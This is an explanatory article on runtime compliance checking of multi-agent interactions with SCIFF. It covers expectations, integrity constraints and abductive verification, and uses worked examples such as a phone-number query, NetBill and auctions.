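# Runtime Compliance Checking of Agent Interactions with Expectations and Integrity Constraints

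## What problem does runtime compliance checking solve?

Runtime compliance checking means judging, while agents interact, whether the messages they exchange follow a shared set of rules. An agent is a program or person that decides its own actions and deals with others by sending messages. A separate component does the checking, using only the messages. The method matters most where different firms or people have built the agents, as in an electronic market, and nobody can inspect the programs to prove in advance that they will follow the rules.

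*A Computational Logic-based System for Specification and Verification of Agent Interaction*, Alberti's doctoral thesis, gives a small example of such a judgement. An agent called Alice asks another, Bob, for a phone number. The rules require an agent that receives such a question to give the information or refuse it in less than ten units of time, and an agent that gives the information must not also refuse it. Alice asks at time 10, and Bob answers 5551234 at time 12. A third party that saw both messages can confirm that the exchange followed the rules without knowing how Bob works or why Bob answered. It can't tell whether 5551234 is the right number, because neither rule requires the answer to be true.

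Each of the two messages is called an event, which is something observable that happens at a time and is written H(event, time). The events recorded so far are called the history, and the rules the interaction should follow are called the protocol. The third party is a monitor, a component that observes events and reports whether the agents are following the rules.

*Specification, Execution and Verification of Interaction Protocols* (Chesani, 2007) traces protocols back to communication protocols, which are strict rules for moving data between two machines. Agents need looser rules. In Chesani's e-commerce example, an agent is free to accept or reject a deal, but once it accepts, it should fulfil the deal's obligations. Bob had a similar choice between informing and refusing. The monitor therefore has no single correct sequence of actions to compare with the history, and has to work out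 what each choice entails.

### Open societies of agents

If one firm had written both Alice and Bob, it could read the code and perhaps prove that Bob always replies in time. In an open society of agents, nobody has that assurance. Researchers have used "open" in two senses. In the first, any agent may join or leave without restriction, and it joins by starting an interaction with a member. In the second, which Alberti takes from Artikis and co-authors, the members' behaviour is unpredictable, their internal architecture is neither public nor observable, and they need not share any goals.

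The two senses are independent in principle, but Alberti expects them to go together. A society with free entry has to deal with strangers, some of them malicious, and a society that already admits malicious strangers gains little from other restrictions on entry. Mello, Torroni and colleagues (2003), in *A logic-based approach to model interaction amongst computees*, lean towards the second sense. They also repeat a warning about the first, that societies with free entry and no monitoring or constraints on members are often unstable and hard to trust. *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols* makes the stronger claim that without a rigorous means of verifying compliance, "the very idea of protocols for interoperation is subverted".

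Openness also limits what a rule can usefully require. A rule can require Bob to reply before time 20, because others can see whether he does, but requiring him to be willing to help is useless if nobody can inspect his internal state.

### Meanings that an observer can check

Early agent communication languages went beyond this limit. Such a language is a fixed set of message types, such as tell, request or promise, each with a defined meaning. Two prominent proposals, KQML and FIPA-ACL, defined those meanings by what the agents believe, want and intend. According to Mello and colleagues, KQML's *tell* requires the sender to believe the statement and know that the receiver wants to know about it, and the conversation is complete when the receiver knows that the sender believes it. A FIPA *request* is proper only if the sender believes that the receiver can perform the action but does not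 yet intend to.

Munindar Singh criticized this "mentalistic" approach in 1998. He argued, and Mello and colleagues agree, that such definitions suppose that agents can read each other's minds. An observer who sees a *tell* cannot find out whether the sender believed it, and so cannot say whether the sender used the language correctly. Even access to the sender's program might not settle the matter, because most programs contain nothing that one could confidently identify as a belief. Torroni, Yolum, Singh and colleagues (2009) add, in the chapter *Modelling Interactions via Commitments and Expectations*, that mental definitions restrict how builders may construct their agents.

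One solution was to specify which sequences of messages were permitted, without referring to agents' beliefs, so that an observer could check compliance. But critics objected that these conversations were rigid and that there were no general rules for extending or merging them. A list of permitted sequences also does not specify what the messages mean.

Social semantics defines a message's meaning as what it changes between the agents, in a form that others can observe. In the definitions that Mello and colleagues propose, a *request* creates no expectation on its own. If the receiver accepts, it is expected to do what was requested within a fixed time of accepting. A *promise* creates such an expectation immediately. These definitions don't depend on what the agents believe. Mello and colleagues compare this with human contracts, which bind the people who sign them whether or not they fully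 understand the terms.

The two main ways to track these public effects are commitments, which are promises that one agent owes to another, and expectations, which are statements that some event should or should not happen. Torroni and colleagues report that social semantics became much more widely adopted than mentalistic semantics. They are not neutral, since they developed both of the approaches that the chapter presents, but the argument from observability does not depend on how widely social semantics was adopted.

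It has a weakness with *inform*, which means asserting that something is true. Mello and colleagues would like to make the sender answerable for that truth, but they ask who would verify it. The definition works if the society has a neutral party that knows enough to decide. Otherwise, they think the only way is probably to attach no expectation to an *inform* and let the hearer judge how far to trust the speaker. The example of Bob's phone number raises this verification problem.

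### Three kinds of verification

The choice of semantics determines what can be verified later. Guerin and Pitt (2003), in *Verification and Compliance Testing*, considered agents that make legally binding contracts for their owners. They argued that the possible tests depend on how the language defines its messages and on what information is available about the agents' internals, their observable behaviour and the rules. Their classification of verification into three types has become standard in this literature, and Mello and colleagues apply it to an auction.

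The auction has two bidders, an auctioneer, and an agent that draws random numbers. Each bidder bids high or low. A lone high bidder wins, and if the bids are equal, the random draw decides. The winner pays 3⅔ for a high bid or 3 for a low one.

Type 1 verification proves, before an agent runs, that it will always comply. This requires the agent's program or a faithful representation of it. For the first bidder, a verifier would list every action that the protocol can require, such as buying the lot after winning. For each action, the verifier would then collect the sets of events that trigger the requirement and the sets of events that make the bidder's program perform the action. If every triggering set includes all the events in some set that makes the program act, the bidder always acts when it should.

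Type 2 verification checks compliance by observation, using the protocol and the messages without any knowledge of how the bidder works inside. Mello and colleagues imagine "police" agents that listen in on the exchanges and compare them with the rules as they occur. Chesani points out that the same check can run afterwards on a log.

Type 3 verification proves a property of the protocol itself, again before anything runs. In the auction, one such property is that if both bidders bid high and the draw picks the first, the first buys the lot at 3⅔. The proof uses only the rules, so it too is possible when the agents are unknown. But Alberti states that the property holds provided the agents follow the protocol, so a Type 3 proof doesn't show whether a particular bidder will pay.

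Of the three, only observation checks what an unknown agent actually does. But it reveals a violation only after the agent has committed it. Unlike a Type 1 proof, which covers every future run, it also covers only the run so far, so a bidder that has always complied may still default later.

Proving an agent's properties in advance is not always possible, even when its code is available. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) gives the example of agents that learn new knowledge or rules while running. Some of their properties are difficult or impossible to check fully in advance, and repeating the check after each round of learning does not solve this. The paper therefore treats runtime verification, which does not require stopping the agent, as a complement to proof and testing.

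To check compliance by observation, a monitor needs a record that the agent did not simply write itself, and rules definite enough for the monitor to identify a violation. Both are current issues for the agent protocols of 2026. On the first, *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages that carry their own evidence, accepts a claim as proven only on records written by a party other than the agent; all 72 claims backed only by the agent's own report remained unproven. On the second, *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) examines whether a protocol's text has enough normative content to state a safety property. It reports a failed check as a protocol violation only where the text says "MUST". The failure counts as a recommendation gap if the text says "SHOULD", and as a gap in the design if the documentation lacks the requirement.

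### The SOCS project

The use of expectations for this purpose originated in SOCS ("Societies of Computees"), a European research project whose brochure defined computees as "agents in computational logic". According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, SOCS ran from 1 January 2002 to 30 June 2005 and cost €1,912,105, of which the EU contributed €1,707,000. Imperial College London coordinated the project, and SOCS's *Project Partners and Background* lists the other members as the universities of Pisa, Cyprus, Bologna and Ferrara and City University London.

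According to SOCS's *Project General Objective*, existing techniques produced either low-level implementations with no clear logical reading, which nobody could verify, or abstract specifications that in many cases required too much computation to be practical. The project partners wanted models that people could both reason about formally and run. They planned three phases of about a year each, covering formal models, computational models, and verification with experiments.

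Part of the work concerned a single computee's knowledge, goals and plans. The part on societies, carried out in Bologna and Ferrara, produced SCIFF and SOCS-SI. SCIFF combines a language for writing protocols with a proof procedure for checking histories against them. SOCS-SI is the software tool that feeds messages to SCIFF and displays the results. According to its CORDIS entry, SOCS-SI was built because it is unrealistic to assume that agents in an open society will always comply.

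The partners chose logic programming, Alberti explains, because a logic program has a clear declarative meaning and can be executed as written. By contrast, Chesani cites the specification of TCP, the protocol that controls internet connections, which describes the protocol's states and transitions in natural language. Each developer has to interpret the prose and may introduce bugs. SOCS added abduction, a form of reasoning that adopts hypotheses which fit the rules and the known facts. Abduction seemed a natural choice for open societies, where one cannot predict or enforce what an agent will do and can only hypothesise about it.

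### Enough logic to read the rules

Logic programs describe things with terms. A term may be a constant, such as `alice` or `10`, or a structure made of other terms. For example, `query_ref(phone_number)` represents a question about the phone number, and `tell(alice, bob, query_ref(phone_number), d1)` represents Alice asking Bob that question in the conversation labelled `d1`. Names that begin with a capital letter are variables, which can stand for any term, so `tell(A, B, query_ref(Info), D)` describes any agent asking any agent for anything in any conversation. An atom is a statement about terms that can be true or false. For example, `H(tell(alice, bob, query_ref(phone_number), d1), 10)` means that Alice asked her question at time 10.

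The program itself is a list of rules called clauses, with the conclusion written first. `Head ← Body` means that the head holds if everything in the body holds. A clause without a body is a plain fact, and Alberti's knowledge base for the phone example consists of a single one, `qr_deadline(10)`, which sets the time limit. A fuller clause might define lateness:

`late(T1, T) ← qr_deadline(TD), T1 ≥ T + TD`

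A reply at time T1 to a question asked at time T is late if T1 is at least T plus the limit. Bob's reply at 12 is not late, because 12 is less than 10 + 10. A body may also contain `not`, which in logic programming usually means that the program cannot prove the statement after it.

The checker applies a general rule to a particular message by unification, which means finding values for the variables that make two terms identical. The pattern `tell(A, B, query_ref(Info), D)` unifies with Alice's message if A is `alice`, B is `bob`, Info is `phone_number` and D is `d1`. The same values apply in the rest of the rule, so the expected reply, `tell(B, A, inform(Info, Answer), D)`, becomes `tell(bob, alice, inform(phone_number, Answer), d1)`. Only Answer still has no value, and Bob's message sets it to 5551234. The same message from a different agent would not unify, because the sender must be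 `bob`.

A variable in a rule can mean "for all" or "for some". The rule about replying holds for all agents A and B, all questions and all times of asking, but it requires only some answer at some time before the deadline. The ban on refusing applies to all refusals, whenever they are sent. If Bob has given the number, a refusal of it in the same conversation breaks the rule even if it came before the answer.

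## How are expected and forbidden messages written in logic?

Besides `H(event, time)`, which records an event that happened, SCIFF has two kinds of statement about what agents should do. `E(event, time)` means that the event should happen at that time, and `EN(event, time)` means that it should not. The exchange about Bob's phone number can supply an example of all three:

```
H(tell(alice, bob, query_ref(phone_number), d1), 10)
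E(tell(bob, alice, inform(phone_number, Answer), d1), T1)
EN(tell(bob, alice, refuse(phone_number), d1), Tr)
```

Alice asked at time 10. Bob should tell her the number at some time T1, and he should not refuse at any time Tr.

A recorded event never contains a variable, because SCIFF's designers assume that the monitor learns every relevant detail of an event when it happens. An H condition in a rule may contain variables, so that it can match many events. Times are whole numbers, and the protocol designer picks the unit. Mello and colleagues suggest a day or an hour for a slow-moving society and a minute or a second for a faster one. If the same event happens twice, SCIFF counts it as two events only if the times differ. The designer also decides what an event is. Chesani allows anything that a term can describe, including a bank clerk handing cash to a customer, as long as the monitor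 can get the information.

Expectations may contain variables too, such as `Answer` here, since a designer often wants to leave part of the behaviour open.

### "Some" and "all"

SCIFF's rules are meant to be easy to read, so a designer never writes "for some" or "for all". A variable's position determines which one applies. A variable in E means "some", so one matching event fulfils the expectation. A variable that occurs only in EN means "all", so every matching event is forbidden.

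Sometimes the same variable occurs in both, and then "some" prevails. Chesani's example, with the times left out, is a task that one agent should carry out undisturbed:

`E(perform(A, t1)) ∧ EN(interrupt(B, A))`

The symbol ∧ means "and". The statement means that some agent A should perform task t1, and no agent B should interrupt that same A. If A meant "all agents" in the second half, the statement would forbid interrupting any agent, even one with no part in the task.

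### "Not expected" is weaker than "expected not to happen"

Expectations can also be negated. `¬E(event)` means that the event is not expected, which is much weaker than `EN(event)`. Mello and colleagues illustrate both with agents that give each other orders. An agent that hears "start" should pass. For "stop", they try two versions of the rule, which produce `EN(pass(yves))` and `¬E(pass(yves))` respectively.

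Suppose David tells Yves to stop, and Yves passes anyway. Yves has broken the rule under the `EN` version but not under the `¬E` version, where the order only means there is no expectation that he will pass. Similarly, if the phone protocol used `¬E` instead of `EN`, Bob could give Alice the number and then refuse it without violating the protocol.

A ¬E statement can still conflict with an expectation. If Thomas has also told Yves to start, the rules produce `E(pass(yves))`, which contradicts `¬E(pass(yves))` just as it contradicts `EN(pass(yves))`. In both versions, no consistent set of expectations satisfies the rules.

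SCIFF uses a different negation for events, `not H(event, time)`, which holds when the history contains no such event. `¬E` must be added explicitly to the set of expectations, usually by a rule, so the absence of an expectation is not enough to establish it.

### The form of a rule

Integrity constraints connect what has happened with what should happen. Each has the form `Body → Head`, which means that if the body holds, the head must hold. The body is a list of conditions joined by "and". These conditions can be events, missing events, expectations, facts from the knowledge base and arithmetic comparisons, but at least one must concern an event or an expectation. The head is a list of alternatives joined by "or", written ∨. Each alternative contains one or more expectations, together with any limits on their times or contents. The head can also be `false`, in which case the body must never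 hold.

A rule can create an expectation that Bob will answer, but it can't add the answer to the history, because H cannot appear in the rule's head.

Alberti gives a rule for conditional promises whose body contains two events:

```
H(conditionalPromise(Speaker, Hearer, cond(Act, Trigger), D), T1) ∧ H(Trigger, T2)
→ E(do(Speaker, Hearer, Act, D), T3) ∧ T3 ≤ max(T1, T2) + τ
```

The speaker promises the hearer to perform an act if a trigger event happens, and τ is the fixed time allowed for the act. Suppose Alice promises Bob at time 10 to give him an umbrella if it starts raining, and τ is 10. The promise alone creates no expectation. When rain starts at time 15, both events in the rule's body are in the history, and the rule produces an expectation that Alice will give Bob the umbrella by time 25. Giving it to him at time 22 fulfils the expectation. If the rain had started at time 5, before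 the promise, the rule would still apply, but the allowance would run from the promise at time 10.

Variables that occur in both the body and the head, such as `Speaker`, `Hearer` and `Act`, mean "all", so the rule covers every promise by anyone to anyone. Variables that occur only in the head follow the convention for E and EN, so `T3` means "some time".

Missing events need a separate convention. Mello and colleagues explain it with the sentence "If I did not say 'propose', you should not say 'accept'", which they write roughly as follows:

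`not H(tell(A, B, propose), T) ∧ T < T1 → EN(tell(B, A, accept), T1)`

SCIFF reads the condition as "at all times T before T1, A did not propose", so the rule forbids B from accepting only if A made no proposal before T1. If T followed the usual convention for variables in a body, the rule would apply separately to each moment before T1. A single moment at which A was not proposing would then forbid the acceptance, even if A had proposed at another moment before T1.

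### Arithmetic and background facts

Ordinary logic programming compares terms without doing arithmetic, so it treats `3 + 2` as a structure made of a plus sign and two numbers, which does not match the number 5. SCIFF borrows from constraint logic programming, in which numbers and symbols such as + and < have their usual meanings and a separate solver works out what they imply. Given `5 = A + 3`, the solver finds that A is 2.

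This matters most for deadlines. If an event happens at time 5 and a rule requires an answer within ten time units, inclusive, the solver narrows the answer's time to the range from 5 to 15. The expectation then amounts to eleven alternatives, one for each time in the range, and the agent violates it only if no matching answer arrives at any of those times.

Limits can apply to the contents of an event as well. Chesani, Mello and Montali (2017), in *Abductive Reasoning on Compliance Monitoring*, give a medical rule:

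```
H(temperature(Patient, Reading), T1) ∧ Reading > 38
→ E(administer_drug(Patient, paracetamol, mg, 1000), T2) ∧ T1 < T2 ∧ T2 < T1 + 10
```

If someone records a temperature above 38 for a patient, that patient should receive 1,000 mg of paracetamol less than ten time units later.

The knowledge base holds the information, other than events, that the rules use. This may be a single number, such as the phone protocol's time limit, or a definition. In Alberti's rules for an auction of several items, a bid for something that is not on sale must receive a losing answer, and a definition in the knowledge base determines whether the items in a bid are on sale.

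Mello and colleagues also use their knowledge base to list the capabilities and duties of each role and the agents that hold it. If one agent asks another to perform an action, the rule creates an expectation only if the first agent's role allows it to ask and the second agent's role includes the duty to act. Designers can write a shorter version of the rule without these conditions, and a program can add them.

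Clauses in the knowledge base may contain expectations. One of Chesani's clauses defines a task as completed if some agent performs it and nobody interrupts that agent. A society can then adopt completing a task as its goal, and SCIFF works out the expectations that would achieve it. Most protocols have no such goal, so the designer sets the goal to `true`.

### The phone protocol line by line

The exchange between Alice and Bob follows a protocol called query-ref, after the message that opens it. It consists of two integrity constraints and one fact:

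```
H(tell(Asker, Replier, query_ref(Info), D), T) ∧ qr_deadline(Limit)
→ E(tell(Replier, Asker, inform(Info, Answer), D), T1) ∧ T1 < T + Limit
∨ E(tell(Replier, Asker, refuse(Info), D), T1) ∧ T1 < T + Limit

H(tell(Replier, Asker, inform(Info, Answer), D), Ti)
→ EN(tell(Replier, Asker, refuse(Info), D), Tr)

qr_deadline(10).
```

The first line is the condition that one agent asks another for some information in dialogue D at time T and the knowledge base gives the time limit. Alice's question matches this condition with T equal to 10, and the fact at the bottom also sets `Limit` to 10.

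The next line gives one way for the replier to comply: sending the information at some time `T1` less than `T + Limit`, which for Bob means before time 20. The line after it gives the other way, a refusal within the same limit. A variable that appears only in the head is local to the alternative that contains it, so the two uses of `T1` are independent. Bob's message at time 12 satisfies the first alternative, so he doesn't need to send a refusal.

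That message also matches the second constraint, which then forbids Bob from sending Alice any refusal of the phone number in dialogue `d1`. The ban does not cover refusals in other dialogues or refusals of other information.

To give agents more time, a designer changes `qr_deadline(10)` and leaves the rules alone.

The rules, as both Alberti and Chesani print them, set a latest time for the reply but no earliest time. If Bob had sent the number in the same dialogue at time 8, before Alice asked, that message would satisfy the expectation, since 8 is less than 20. Adding `T1 > T` to each alternative would fix this, and the paracetamol rule has such a lower limit. Alberti's thesis also has a version of the protocol that applies only to agents that a gatekeeper has admitted. It contains a worse mistake, because its time condition is `T1 < T`, which literally requires the answer to come before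 the question. A checker that used this condition would not accept Bob's answer at 12.

The ban on refusals has no time limit. The University of Bologna's *Mapping Examples*, a collection of standard rule patterns, calls this "responded absence". One such rule is enough to forbid sending both messages, whichever comes first. Alberti's rules for another protocol, FIPA Request, forbid only later messages, so two are needed. One forbids an agent that has agreed to a request from refusing it later, and the other forbids an agent that has refused from agreeing later.

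For some rules the time limit is essential. Mello and colleagues forbid an agent to repeat itself within a dialogue:

`H(tell(X, Y, S, D), T) → EN(tell(X, Y, S, D), T2) ∧ T2 > T`

Without `T2 > T`, the ban would also cover the original message, so every message would break the rule as soon as an agent sent it.

### Rules about what came before

The query-ref protocol allows Bob to send Alice a phone number that she never requested. To prevent this, a designer needs a rule about what should have happened before a given event. Alberti calls such rules backward constraints and calls rules about later events forward constraints.

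He uses both for NetBill, a protocol for selling cheap digital goods such as journal articles. The customer asks for a price, receives a quote, orders the goods and gets them in encrypted form. After the customer pays, the merchant endorses the payment order and passes it to the NetBill server, which transfers the money. The merchant finally sends a receipt with the decryption key. The rule for quotes is a backward one:

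```
H(tell(Merchant, Customer, priceQuote(Product, Quote), Id), T)
→ E(tell(Customer, Merchant, priceRequest(Product), Id), T2) ∧ T2 < T
```

If a merchant quotes a customer a price for a product, the customer should have asked that merchant for the price earlier in the same transaction. A similar rule links an order to an earlier quote. Because the variable `Quote` occurs in both messages, the customer can't order at a price the merchant never offered.

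Six of Alberti's NetBill rules are backward and two are forward. The forward rules apply once the merchant endorses the payment order. The server must then return a signed result, and the merchant must send the receipt. Before that point one party or the other can still withdraw, so a forward rule would demand steps that the protocol leaves optional. Backward rules let a customer receive a quote and leave without ordering, but forbid ordering without a quote.

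The integrity constraints detect a missing step only if someone wrote a rule requiring it. None of the eight constraints as printed links the merchant's endorsed order back to the customer's payment, so a merchant that endorsed an order without receiving any payment message would not violate them.

Backward rules can also enforce a closing time. In a sealed-bid auction, the auctioneer's opening message includes the time when bidding closes. Alberti's rule requires each bid to have an earlier opening message for the same item, with a closing time no earlier than the bid. A late bid breaks the rule because no opening message for that item has a late enough closing time.

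The "propose" and "accept" rule also requires an earlier message, but it does so by forbidding an acceptance unless a proposal came first. A backward constraint would instead create an expectation of the missing proposal. Both detect the same fault but record it differently. With a backward constraint, if a merchant sends an unrequested quote, the unfulfilled expectation is for a message from the customer, who did nothing wrong. An expectation doesn't name the agent responsible for it, and Gavanelli, Alberti and Lamma acknowledge in *Accountable Protocols in Abductive Logic Programming* that in SCIFF it is not always clear which agent is responsible for a violation.

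### Open and closed protocols

An open protocol allows anything it does not forbid. Traditional communication protocols are closed, meaning that anything they do not mention is forbidden. Chesani's example is TCP, which lists the messages each side may send at each stage. Most implementations reset the connection if any other message arrives. A reset can be too drastic for business software that links services across the internet, and many vendors chose to discard unwanted messages instead.

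SCIFF protocols are open unless the designer decides otherwise. Chesani and colleagues show the difference with a sequence in which event b should follow event a. The open version needs one rule:

`H(a, Ta) → E(b, Tb) ∧ Tb > Ta`

Anything else may happen before, between or after the two events. For a closed version they add a ban:

```
H(a, Ta) → E(b, Tb) ∧ Ta < Tb ∧ EN(X, Tx) ∧ Ta < Tx ∧ Tx < Tb
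H(b, Tb) → E(a, Ta) ∧ Ta < Tb ∧ EN(X, Tx) ∧ Ta < Tx ∧ Tx < Tb
```

X and Tx occur only in EN and in the limits on Tx, so they stand for every event at every time between a and b. The strict inequalities exclude a and b themselves from the ban. The second rule is a backward rule that prevents b from occurring without an earlier a.

A history with a at time 1, an unrelated event c at time 2, and b at time 3 satisfies the open version and breaks the closed one. If c happens at time 4 instead, the history satisfies both versions, because the ban covers only the gap between a and b. A designer can therefore close one part of a protocol and leave the rest open.

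SCIFF can also close a whole protocol. According to SWI-Prolog's *SCIFF User's Manual*, turning off the option `allow_events_not_expected`, which is normally on, makes any event without a matching expectation a violation. According to developer notes published by SWI-Prolog, SCIFF checks for this only when it closes the history, so an unexpected message would not cause an immediate alarm.

Before turning the option off for a protocol written in the open style, a designer would have to add an expectation for the opening message, for example in the goal. Otherwise Alice's question would be a violation, because no query-ref rule creates an expectation that she will ask it.

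Even in an open protocol, an event that no rule forbids can restrict what an agent may do later. Bob may send Alice an unrequested phone number under query-ref, but this triggers the ban on refusals. If Alice then asks for the number in the same dialogue, Bob can no longer refuse.

### Rules that the language excludes

SCIFF does not accept every combination of these elements. Its authors call the accepted rules "allowed", and they chose the restrictions to suit the procedure that does the checking. Chesani gives an example of an excluded rule:

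`not H(p(A)) → E(q(A))`

Suppose `p(A)` means that A has paid and `q(A)` means that A explains the delay. The rule then requires an explanation from anyone who hasn't paid. At the start of an interaction the history is empty and nobody has paid, so the rule would require an explanation from every A that the language can describe, including agents that have nothing to do with the transaction. This expectation would have an "all" variable in E, where SCIFF permits only "some".

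The solution is to mention A in an event that did happen:

`H(order(A)) ∧ not H(p(A)) → E(q(A))`

Now the rule applies only to agents that have placed an order, and each order gives A a definite value. Similarly, a variable in a negated fact from the knowledge base must also appear outside the `not`, because otherwise the program would have no particular value to look up.

The remaining restrictions concern arithmetic. Constraint solvers generally deal with "some" variables by looking for a value that fits. An "all" variable in a comparison is harder to handle, and SCIFF accepts it only in limited forms. In a ban, the time of the forbidden event may be compared with the times of recorded events, because the recorded times are known numbers.

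Two of the rules above seem to fall outside these limits. The first rule in the closed version of "a then b" compares Tx with Tb, the time of an expected event that may not have happened yet, so the upper end of the ban is unknown when the rule first applies. The definition in Chesani's 2007 thesis does not allow that comparison. The "propose" and "accept" rule, which dates from 2003, before the definition was published, compares a time that means "all" within the body.

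For the closed sequence, a designer can put both events in the body:

`H(a, Ta) ∧ H(b, Tb) ∧ Ta < Tb → EN(X, Tx) ∧ Ta < Tx ∧ Tx < Tb`

Both ends of the ban are then known. When a and b each happen once, combining this with the open rule and a backward rule that requires an earlier a gives the same result as the closed version. If a and b happen repeatedly, the combination is too strict because it also forbids everything between the first a and the last b.

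### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Expectations are related to the older field of deontic logic, which studies what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted and took its modern form in the 1950s. In *Mapping Deontic Operators to Abductive Expectations*, Alberti, Gavanelli and colleagues mapped deontic operators to expectations so that SCIFF could check agents against norms written in deontic terms. The table applies their mapping to a refusal by Bob.

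| Deontic logic | SCIFF | Meaning for Bob's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | `E` | Bob must refuse |
| Prohibition | `EN` | Bob must not refuse |
| Permission | `¬EN` | Bob may refuse |
| Permission to omit | `¬E` | Bob need not refuse |

Much of deontic logic carries over to SCIFF. Most deontic systems treat a prohibition as an obligation to omit the action, and Alberti and colleagues similarly read `EN(A)` as an expectation that A does not happen. An action can't be both obligatory and forbidden, and SCIFF likewise rejects a set of expectations that contains both `E` and `EN` for the same event. Obligations with deadlines also translate directly. The paper uses a deontic notation from Dignum and co-authors to state that an agent must bring something about before a deadline once some condition holds. The corresponding SCIFF rule has a request in its body and an expected answer within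 two time units in its head.

In deontic logic, whatever is obligatory is also permitted. SCIFF draws this conclusion only if the designer includes the constraint `E(A) → ¬EN(A)`. The designer must also include `EN(A) → ¬E(A)` to get the parallel principle that one may omit what is forbidden.

In SCIFF, `¬EN` corresponds only loosely to deontic permission. Deontic logicians can define a permitted action as one that is not forbidden. In an open SCIFF protocol, an agent may do anything that no rule forbids, even without a `¬EN` statement. Adding `¬EN` contradicts any rule that would forbid the event. SCIFF also has no direct way to represent institutional power, which Artikis and co-authors include in their deontic account of agent societies. An agent has this power if its action counts as valid within the institution, as when only the auctioneer can close an auction. Alberti's thesis lists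 this as a difference between the two approaches.

"Or" causes a more technical mismatch between deontic logic and SCIFF. Suppose Bob must either inform Alice or refuse. In deontic logic this is one obligation with two ways to meet it, and neither informing nor refusing is obligatory by itself. Under the usual semantics, something is obligatory if it holds in every ideal version of the world. If Bob informs in one ideal world and refuses in another, "inform or refuse" holds in both, but neither action does by itself. SCIFF can't put "or" inside an expectation, so it uses two alternatives, one with an expectation that Bob informs and one with an expectation that he refuses. Bob complies by doing either, so the difference doesn't affect a simple check like this one. It would matter to someone who wanted to derive from the rules exactly what Bob is obliged to do.

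An expectation also requires a message only at some time, while a ban applies at all times unless it shares its time variable with an expectation. Bob fulfils his duty by answering once within the deadline, but a duty to keep something true at every moment cannot be expressed as directly. In *Deon+*, Alberti, Gavanelli and Lamma later developed a language in which an obligation or a prohibition can apply either at some time or at all times.

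The two approaches also differ in their semantics. Deontic logic uses the possible worlds of modal logic, whereas SCIFF adopts expectations as hypotheses and compares them with the history. *Deon+* reports a correspondence between the two semantics, which supports the mapping but does not make the concepts identical.

The original mapping does not specify what should follow a violation. Van der Torre and Tan had built a deontic system that searches for the interpretation with the fewest violations. Alberti and colleagues left both minimizing violations and recovering from them to future work.

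## When does a conversation count as compliant, and when is that verdict final?

SCIFF treats expectations as hypotheses. A history complies if SCIFF can find a set of expectations that satisfies the rules and that the recorded events confirm. Compliance checking is therefore a form of abduction, the kind of reasoning a doctor uses to infer an illness from symptoms.

### Diagnosis by abduction

Gavanelli and colleagues imagine a doctor who knows two causes of sneezing:

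```
sneeze ← flu
sneeze ← hay_fever
```

A doctor with a sneezing patient has to reason from the effect back to a cause, whereas deduction would start from flu and conclude that the patient sneezes. Flu and hay fever would each explain the sneezing, so the doctor may adopt either as a hypothesis. But the doctor also accepts an integrity constraint that nobody has flu in summer, `flu ∧ summer → false`, so in summer only hay fever is left. This answer depends on the list of causes being complete. A patient who had just inhaled pepper would also get a diagnosis of hay fever, because the program has no clause about pepper.

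An abductive logic program has three parts. The knowledge base KB holds the clauses and facts. The abducibles are statements that no clause can prove but that the program may assume, here `flu` and `hay_fever`. The integrity constraints IC limit which assumptions can stand. Given a goal G, such as the observed sneezing, abduction looks for a set Δ of abducibles with two properties:

```
KB ∪ Δ ⊨ G
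KB ∪ Δ ⊨ IC
```

The symbol ∪ combines sets of statements, and ⊨ means "entails". In the example, Δ contains only `hay_fever`.

Alberti, Gavanelli and colleagues give a second example in *Abduction with Hypotheses Confirmation*, in which three diseases could explain a symptom. The first and third exclude each other, and the second should come with a high temperature. A positive test result rules out the first disease. The patient then turns out to have a low temperature, which rules out the second and leaves only the third. Classical abduction works from fixed knowledge and stops once it has a consistent explanation, whereas real doctors go on to order tests. SCIFF also accepts new events as they happen and drops the hypotheses that they contradict.

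### The conditions for compliance

To read a protocol this way, Chesani treats the knowledge base and the history together as the program. The abducibles are the statements `E`, `EN`, `¬E` and `¬EN`, and the integrity constraints are the protocol's rules. The goal is usually `true`, which requires nothing. The program grows during the interaction because each new event adds a fact to the history.

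The doctor's hypothesis of hay fever explains the sneezing, whereas the expectation that Bob will answer specifies what he should do without explaining why he does it. His message confirms the expectation, so Chesani and colleagues describe compliance as a sort of hypothesis confirmation.

A finished history complies with a protocol if at least one set Δ meets all of the following conditions:

1. The knowledge base and Δ entail the goal.
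2. The knowledge base, the history and Δ together entail every integrity constraint. Whenever the body of a rule holds, one of the alternatives in its head must hold too.
3. Δ never contains a statement together with its negation, such as `E` and `¬E` for the same event.
4. Δ never contains both `E` and `EN` for the same event at the same time.
5. Every `E` in Δ has a matching event in the history.
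6. No `EN` in Δ has a matching event in the history.

These conditions apply to particular values. If an answer is expected at some time before 20 and arrives at 12, the expectation can become one for an answer at 12. A ban on refusals at all times stands for a separate ban at each time. An event can therefore be expected at 12 and forbidden from 15 onwards without contradiction.

The definition does not specify how to find Δ. SCIFF has a proof procedure for that. *Verifiable agent interaction in abductive logic programming* (Alberti, Chesani and colleagues, 2008) gives results on the procedure's termination, soundness and completeness, which connect its answers to the definition.

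A history complies with the protocol if at least one possible set Δ meets the conditions, and violates it only if every possible set fails. For example, query-ref lets Bob either inform Alice or refuse, and each choice leads to a different Δ. If he informs her, the set that expects a refusal fails condition 5, but the history can still comply through the set that expects him to inform her.

An agent can do something that a rule forbids without making the history non-compliant. In an example from Gavanelli and colleagues, Alice sends Bob a message a1. The rule then offers two alternatives: Bob replies a2 and nobody sends him the message "forbid", or Bob replies a3. If John sends Bob "forbid", the first alternative fails, but Bob can still make the history compliant by replying a3, because the ban belongs only to the first alternative. A designer who wants to forbid John's message in every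 case has to put the ban in a separate rule.

### Four versions of Alice's conversation

In each of the following versions, Alice asks for the phone number at time 10 in dialogue `d1`. The reply must come less than ten units later, so 19 is the last permitted time.

Suppose that Bob sends the number at 12 and nothing else happens. Alice's question triggers the rule about replying, and Bob's message triggers the ban on refusals. This set satisfies both rules:

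```
E(tell(bob, alice, inform(phone_number, 5551234), d1), 12)
EN(tell(bob, alice, refuse(phone_number), d1), Tr)
```

The history contains the expected message and no refusal, so it complies. Bob fulfils the first expectation at 12, and no later event can change that. But the ban on refusing covers all times, so he could still break it later. The verdict "compliant" is therefore provisional from 12 and becomes final only when no more events can occur.

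Now suppose Bob stays silent. Both alternatives require a message by time 19, so he can still comply until then. From time 20 on, no new message can match either expectation, so the violation is certain, and sending the number at time 21 would not repair it.

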